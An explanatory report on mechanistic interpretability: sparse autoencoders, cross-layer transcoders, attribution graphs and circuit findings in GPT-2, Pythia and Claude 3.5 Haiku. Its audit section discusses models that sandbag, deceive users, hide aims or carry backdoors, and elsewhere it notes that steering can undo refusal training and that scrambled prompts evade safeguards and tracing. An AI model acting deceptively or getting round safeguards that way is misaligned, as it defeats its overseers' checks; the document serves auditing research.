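# From Features to Circuits in Large Language Models, and Auditing Models by Their Internal Mechanisms

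## What features, circuits and internal audits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they do not write the steps the trained model follows to produce an answer, and they almost never know what those steps are. Researchers try to recover the steps from the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values that arise inside it as it processes a text). They look for features, which are units of internal activity that stand for something a person can describe, and for circuits, which are sets of connected features or other parts that together produce a behaviour. An internal audit uses such findings to judge whether a model is safe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for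 this work, under which people understand a network when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

### A forward pass, step by step

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes text in forward passes, each of which ends in a prediction of the next piece of text. A fluent reader would expect the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences like this, in which the model has to supply the indirect object, to study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019.

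The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here they are thirteen words and a comma. For each token it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in terms of this stream, and much later circuit work follows them. At layer i,

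rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP layer adds. Because each layer adds to the stream, a late layer can pick up directly what an early layer wrote.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then copies a transformed version of the information at each into the current position, in proportion to the weights. One pair of matrices determines the weights, and another determines what the head copies. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. At the final "to" of the example, a few heads in the late layers put most of their weight on "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name.

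The MLP (feed-forward) layer then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of values, passes these through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length. Each value in the longer list corresponds to one MLP neuron.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases and gave it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is lower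 presumably because the right name had to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, not only the other name.

### From neurons to features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so an auditor can't read a model neuron by neuron as if each stood for one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers use to fetch web pages) and Korean text. An auditor who sees only a high value on that neuron can't tell which of the four is present. Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

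*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, but with some interference, so that when one concept is active, concepts with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

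"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. These errors do little harm as long as the features seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out some of them.

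*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the two conditions for superposition, sparse features and some tolerance of interference. It infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. It is less certain how far any of this describes full-sized models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since disputed the common conclusion that neurons make poor building blocks for circuits.

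If concepts do lie along directions that no single neuron reveals, someone has to find those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did so with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector x, which in the residual stream of the small model Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and computes a list c with one coefficient per dictionary feature, setting negative coefficients to zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

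L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The right term is the sparsity loss, the sum of the coefficients, and α sets its weight. Minimizing their sum trains the SAE to copy the activation accurately while using few features. The researchers held every feature direction to a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients by lengthening the directions.

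*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a one-layer transformer within weeks of the first results. Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. The method has changed little, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same encoder and decoder, trained on activations from a large body of text while the language model stays frozen.

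Some features are specific. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responded only to apostrophes, and separate ones for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Others are hard to describe. When the researchers tested how well GPT-4's labels for the first five features in one dictionary predicted those features' activity on other text, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

SAEs also lose information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a concept and finds nothing,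 the model may still represent that concept.

### Why a list of features is not yet an explanation

Suppose an SAE applied to the running example found features for "Mary", a repeated name, shops and giving, all active at the final "to". This would not show whether the repeated-name feature caused the model to prefer Mary or merely accompanied that preference. Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs find directions in activations, while the mechanisms that turn one activation into the next are in the weights. To learn which features cause which, researchers interfere with the model partway through a forward pass and observe what changes.

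The simplest interference is ablation, which means switching a part off. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the score of the token "s" fell most, as expected for a feature that helps complete words like "let's". The choice of "off" value matters because zero is arbitrary and later layers may depend on a part's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and instead used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name appears at a given position but removes which name it is.

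Activation patching compares two prompts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is", save an internal value, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the value carries information about the country. Patching cannot locate information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

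In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract it, to change the model's behaviour. For instance, they have found a direction in chat models that helps cause the models to refuse harmful requests, and they can largely undo refusal training by intervening on it. Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction to the same degree without intervention, so it works best alongside ablation or patching.

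### Circuits before 2025

Wang and colleagues combined such tests to trace the whole route from prompt to answer. They worked backwards from the logits, patching one path between components at a time, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. At its core, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John. The name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

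With all the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference. If the model works by discarding repeated names, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. In prompts with an extra mention of the right name, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally.

In the same experiments, ablating every name-mover head at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, previously inactive in this role, took over the copying. A researcher who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the name-mover heads hardly mattered. The team also did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task without them. The explanation did not transfer straightforwardly to GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where some of the heads that drove the output did not attend to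 the names. Explaining how that model does this one narrow task would have meant repeating much of the manual work, and it was still far smaller than the best models of its day.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the slowest part of that handwork. A researcher still picks a behaviour, a set of prompts, a measure of success and the units to examine, such as attention heads and MLP layers. Their algorithm, ACDC, then starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between these units. It replaces the value on each connection with one from an altered prompt and deletes the connection if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections,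 and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's agreement with circuits that researchers found by hand is limited evidence that it works, because those circuits probably also have missing and unnecessary parts. ACDC tended to miss heads in GPT-2 small that make the right answer less likely, and its results varied with the threshold and the measure of success. Researchers still had to work out what each remaining part does. Each test of a connection requires another forward pass, so the computation needed rises steeply with larger models or finer units. Researchers wanted finer units because whole heads do many unrelated jobs.

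Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the units. One of their examples pairs "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measures how strongly the model favours "are" over "is". Patching every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here m is the preference for "are", a is a feature's activation, and the bracket is the difference in that activation between the two prompts. The estimate multiplies the preference's sensitivity to the feature by the change in the feature's activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the sensitivities, cover all features at once. The team mostly used a slower but more accurate version that combines sensitivities from ten points between the two activation values.

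In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while around 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues have since revised this contrast by measuring neurons inside the MLP layer instead of at its output. The original study's more informative result for auditing came from a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. One of the researchers could see why by reading the 67 features in its circuit. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them, after which the answers matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0% of the time, close to chance. Nothing in the labelled training data could have separated the two signals.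 This small audit succeeded on a model of 70 million parameters with a flaw that the researchers had planted.

Size was again the obstacle, because the method needs SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Marks and colleagues named training these SAEs as the main bottleneck. The SAEs also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. The circuits include this remainder as error nodes, which affect the output but can't be interpreted. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) later replaced SAEs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, to draw attribution graphs of single prompts.

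### What an internal audit might answer

A white-box audit examines a model's weights and activations, while a black-box audit can use only its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues argue that tests of outputs can miss a model that underperforms on purpose or tailors dishonest answers to a user's beliefs. They argue that this danger grows when training rewards models for seeming to have the properties evaluators check for. A white-box audit's added value depends on the question, because some questions require the auditor to understand far more of the model than others.

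An auditor can use circuits most directly to explain why a model gave a particular answer, and can test the explanation with patching or ablation on the same prompt. The explanation may not apply much beyond that prompt. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a model well on average over a set of prompts but badly on any single one.

Whether a model has a hidden aim, one it pursues without disclosing, is a broader question, since the auditor does not know in advance what the aim is or which prompts would reveal it. A rough method can still help here, because even a feature with an imprecise label may give the auditor a suspicion to test by steering, ablation or ordinary questioning.

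Sometimes the auditor knows what to look for, such as a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger) or a mechanism for deceiving users. This narrows the search, but a feature that is active when a model deceives may also be active when it only processes text about deception. Sharkey and colleagues consider an alarm based on such a feature useful because it would still detect deception. But the alarm is weak evidence that a particular model is deceptive until a causal test shows that the feature affects the model's behavior.

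The hardest question is whether a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. One good example can show that a mechanism is present, but showing that none exists requires ruling it out in every part of the model and for every input the model might receive. Researchers hope to do this by listing all of a model's components and checking that none is dangerous, an approach called "enumerative safety." If the list were complete, even crude labels might be enough to support a narrower claim, such as that nothing in the network concerns bioweapons. Current methods do not produce a complete list, because they leave error nodes that no one can interpret, their dictionaries lack concepts the model has, and some heads take up a task only after others fail. A mathematical proof would be stronger still, but the example that Sharkey and colleagues give only guarantees bounds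 on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, and even this was very difficult to obtain.

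## Tracing one answer through a model with an attribution graph

An attribution graph can help an auditor see why a model gave a particular answer. It estimates, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025 and introduced it with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model, 18L, completes with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model presumably has not memorized the acronym and must build it from the initials of three words. It must do this in one step because "DAG" is a single token.

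### Replacing the MLP layers with features

In the circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE features, the path from one feature to the next could pass through the model's own MLP layers. Because an MLP is nonlinear, a feature's effect through it depends on what else is in the residual stream. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer with a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already traced circuits through transcoders that each cover one layer. Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of that procedure but used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

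At layer ℓ, the CLT's encoder turns the residual stream x into a list of feature activations a:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

E is a matrix with one row per feature. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

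Each feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh( c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ ), summed over all features in all layers

Here y is the real MLP output, dᵢ is the set of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one, and the sparsity penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ keeps the CLT from lowering the loss just by rescaling activations and decoder vectors, as the fixed-length directions do in an SAE.

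The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest of these had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%, so the fit was worse on the commercial model.

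CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2, training a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a CLT with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours. An auditor needs to train the CLT only once per model and can then use it to trace any number of prompts.

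A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. Models often repeat the same information across layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature for it each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. But the original model may really work through those steps, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes it. A later section covers such unfaithful circuits.

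### A copy of the model that holds for one prompt

With a trained CLT, the researchers can build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for CLT features. For 18L, the largest replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of next tokens. This test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because a small mistake in one layer's output changes the input to the next layer's features, which were trained only on the original model's activations.

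A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale steady. They also add a constant error term to each reconstructed MLP output, equal to the real output minus the reconstruction.

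On that prompt, every activation and output of the local replacement model now matches the original exactly. But the match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the original computes its answer through the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

The fixed values also make the effect of one feature on the next linear. In the original model, raising a feature's activation changes the input to every later MLP. It can also change the attention patterns and the size of the residual stream, which determines the normalization denominators. In the local replacement model, transcoder features replace the MLPs, and the attention patterns and denominators are fixed. A feature can then affect a later one only through the residual stream, which adds contributions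 together, and through attention heads, which multiply what they copy by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight. Doubling the source feature's activation therefore doubles its contribution. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold of the feature that receives the contributions.

### Adding up a feature's inputs

Each edge in the graph gives the contribution of a source s to a target t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

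The activation a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s→t) measures how strongly the source's output feeds the target. To calculate it, the researchers follow the source's decoder vectors along every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to the target's layer and position, then take the dot product of the result and the target's encoder vector. The weight is "virtual" because the model doesn't store it as a single parameter.

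The sum of the incoming edges is the target's preactivation, its value before the threshold applies:

h(t) = Σ a(s) w(s→t)

The sum covers active features in earlier layers at the same or earlier token positions, the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for the words of the prompt), and the error terms. Embeddings and error terms have no activation, so each contributes its vector directly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating models, explains that the graph breaks down the preactivation because, unlike the activation, it is an exact sum of its sources and remains informative when the feature is off.

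Suppose a target has a threshold of 0.5 and receives input from two features, one active at 2.0 with a weight of 0.6 and the other active at 1.0 with a weight of −0.3, plus an error term that adds 0.2.

h = (2.0 × 0.6) + (1.0 × −0.3) + 0.2 = 1.1

This is above the threshold, so the target is active at 1.1. Removing the feature that was active at 2.0 lowers the sum to −0.1, which switches off the target and removes everything it contributed to later features. Removing the feature that was active at 1.0 raises the sum to 1.4, because that feature inhibited the target. The remaining 0.2 in the original sum has no known interpretation.

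Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who released an open implementation called *circuit-tracer*, explain that one backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources. The computation needed for a full graph therefore grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt.

### Pruning, and the graph for "DAG"

With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones matter, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. In the toy example the inputs have sizes 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which become shares of about 71%, 18% and 12%. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

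B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. On a similar acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a more generous one left 236.

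Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens. In the toy example, this would be 88% for the target. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the stricter replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. When 18L completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37 because longer chains have more places where errors can enter.

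The researchers label each feature by reading texts on which it is active and looking at the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different capitalisations and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers do this grouping by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace it.

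In the simplified graph, three paths lead from the words to the answer, "DAG". Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the first position of the acronym, "Analytics" does the same for an A in the second, and "Group" for a G in the third. These feed features that promote "DAG", with a "say DA_" group as an intermediate step. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at its start, also raise the score of "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Its N is already in the prompt, and the researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

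Error nodes, which represent the error terms, have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. This did little harm in the acronym example, but it blocked the trace in another, where Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so no one could trace what had activated the refusal features. CLTs tend to fit unusual text badly, and people often use such text to get around a model's safeguards, so the method may be weakest on the prompts that most concern auditors.

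A standard graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. For example, a model may answer a question partly because other features suppress one that would normally make it decline. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues found candidates by comparing pairs of similar prompts.

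### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the acronym, they reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group. Reversing the sign of the single "say _A" feature hardly affected the answer, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to get a larger effect. The corresponding group for D, which had six features, had a stronger effect.

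These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect. Under those conditions, suppressing one feature is almost certain to affect the next directly, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that effects further along are a stronger test. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C also falls is informative. The researchers often had to reverse activations when setting them to zero might have seemed enough, and they suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

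In a broader test on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on the features downstream. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, which is good enough to suggest what to test next. They also made the same changes inside the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but already differed noticeably in size. The gap widened with every further layer, and larger dictionaries were no better. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust a single link in a graph than a long chain of links.

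### What frozen attention leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves part of the computation out of the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why the attention heads chose that token over the others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many such cases their graphs were "essentially useless".

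Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in July 2025 with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score depends on two positions, the query, where the head is collecting information, and the key, where the information might come from. Before the step that turns scores into weights, the score is

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams at the query and the key, and W combines the two matrices that determine where the head looks. Since each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, the researchers can multiply out the product:

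score = Σ a(i) a(j) [ v(i)ᵀ W v(j) ] + terms for bias and error

Here i indexes the features at the query, j indexes the features at the key, and v is a feature's direction. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the researchers can rank the pairs by size.

In the Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from the input to 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

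The researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that each route passes through at most one head. However, these edges also pass through the MLPs, so effects are no longer linear and an explanation may hold only very close to the original prompt.

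Attention heads can explain an answer better than features do. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer drew on much the same generic noun features at "banana", so these could not explain the difference. But one set of heads attended when "banana" was paired with "yellow", and a different set attended when it was paired with "red". When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads alone, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first recalled the right colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

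The method explains attention scores but not the full attention pattern, in which more attention to one position leaves less for the others. To learn why a head did not attend to a token, researchers still have to look through the terms themselves. Errors also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads pick out the right option through "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

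Others have tried to make attention easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, called Lorsa heads, only a few of which are active on any token. Each head writes along a single direction, much like an SAE feature. The OpenMOSS group has combined these heads with transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that anyone can now draw attribution graphs that use both for Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia.

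*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens. In GPT-2, 90% of the attention-based effect then ran through 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary model. The explanations are simpler, but they apply to the retrained model, so an auditor would still have to show that the deployed model works the same way.

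### A replication on a circuit people already knew

Most attribution graphs can't be checked against a known mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tried the method on a task whose mechanism was partly known, the same kind of year-completion task on which ACDC recovered a circuit that researchers had found by hand. In that circuit, MLP neurons in GPT-2 small lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time.

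The researchers drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. For each feature, they calculated how much it raised or lowered every possible two-digit answer, for every possible starting year. Many of the features were clearly relevant to the task. The one with the strongest edge to the answer "18" tends to be active just before the later year in a list of dates, even when that year is in Roman numerals. The researchers found this feature without the careful, hand-designed experiments of the original study.

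The match with the known circuit was only partial. That same feature favours years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the answer only when the war began in 1711. Another, the 14th most influential of 137, pushed towards smaller numbers, the wrong direction for the task. One unexpected feature favours even numbers after odd ones and is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggested it might represent opposites in general.

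Goodfire could not explain why the features' effects often differed from what their most activating texts suggested. Part of the mismatch with the known circuit may come from choosing the features with a single prompt, whereas the earlier researchers had combined many. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote in their introduction to a joint study by five organisations that attribution graphs have helped to reveal how features combine on a prompt. The study calls the graphs "execution traces", records of one run that do not directly give the general algorithm. On that view, a graph for 1711 can be accurate for that year without showing the general rule for comparing years. A later section covers attempts to connect many prompts.

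### Open tools and the models they reach

Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw attribution graphs for many open models. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to compute, prune and display the graphs, and to run the interventions that test them. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a web browser for a few small models. Circuit-tracer needs transcoders for each model it analyzes. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

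Once the transcoders exist, generating a graph takes far less time than interpreting it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that tracing took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, using at most the 7,500 most influential features.

Training new CLTs has become easier too. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, which splits the features across several chips and compresses the stored activations. They used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. The resulting graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8, although their attention patterns are still frozen. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes transcoders trained on a larger model,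 Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but routes each token through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks.

It is less clear what a transcoder should be trained to do. In the joint study that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This worked, but the graphs' replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. A more modest change, *Cross-Layer TopK*, raised the score by 0.04 over 100 prompts. It applies a single limit of 360 active features per token across all layers, where an earlier design gave each layer a fixed quota.

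## What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. They labelled and grouped the features in each graph before running any tests that changed those features inside the model, so the results could not influence the labels.

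### Two-step recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activate features about Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups promote "Austin". The shortcut is a direct edge from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin".

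Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting one group of features at a time to −2 times its normal activation. Suppressing the Texas features reduced the probability of "Austin" to 6%. Suppressing the Dallas features made other state capitals the most likely answers, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model answer "Texas" 76% of the time.

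They then replaced the Texas features with features for other places. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and added them at double strength to the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for places that are not US states needed eight times their normal activation, but those for British Columbia still produced "Victoria" (92%), and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople" (93%).

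The swaps are good evidence for the two-step route. The prompt doesn't mention California or Byzantium, so later parts of the model must be able to find the capital of whichever place the features represent. The tests provide less evidence about the shortcut. A negative activation pushes the model away from Texas, which is a stronger change than removing Texas, so we can't tell from the fall to 6% how much each route normally contributes.

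### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These seem to be the ordinary features for the two words, not special ones for planning. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

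Given the second line up to "starving", the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. Steering towards "green" at each token in turn had an effect only at the line break.

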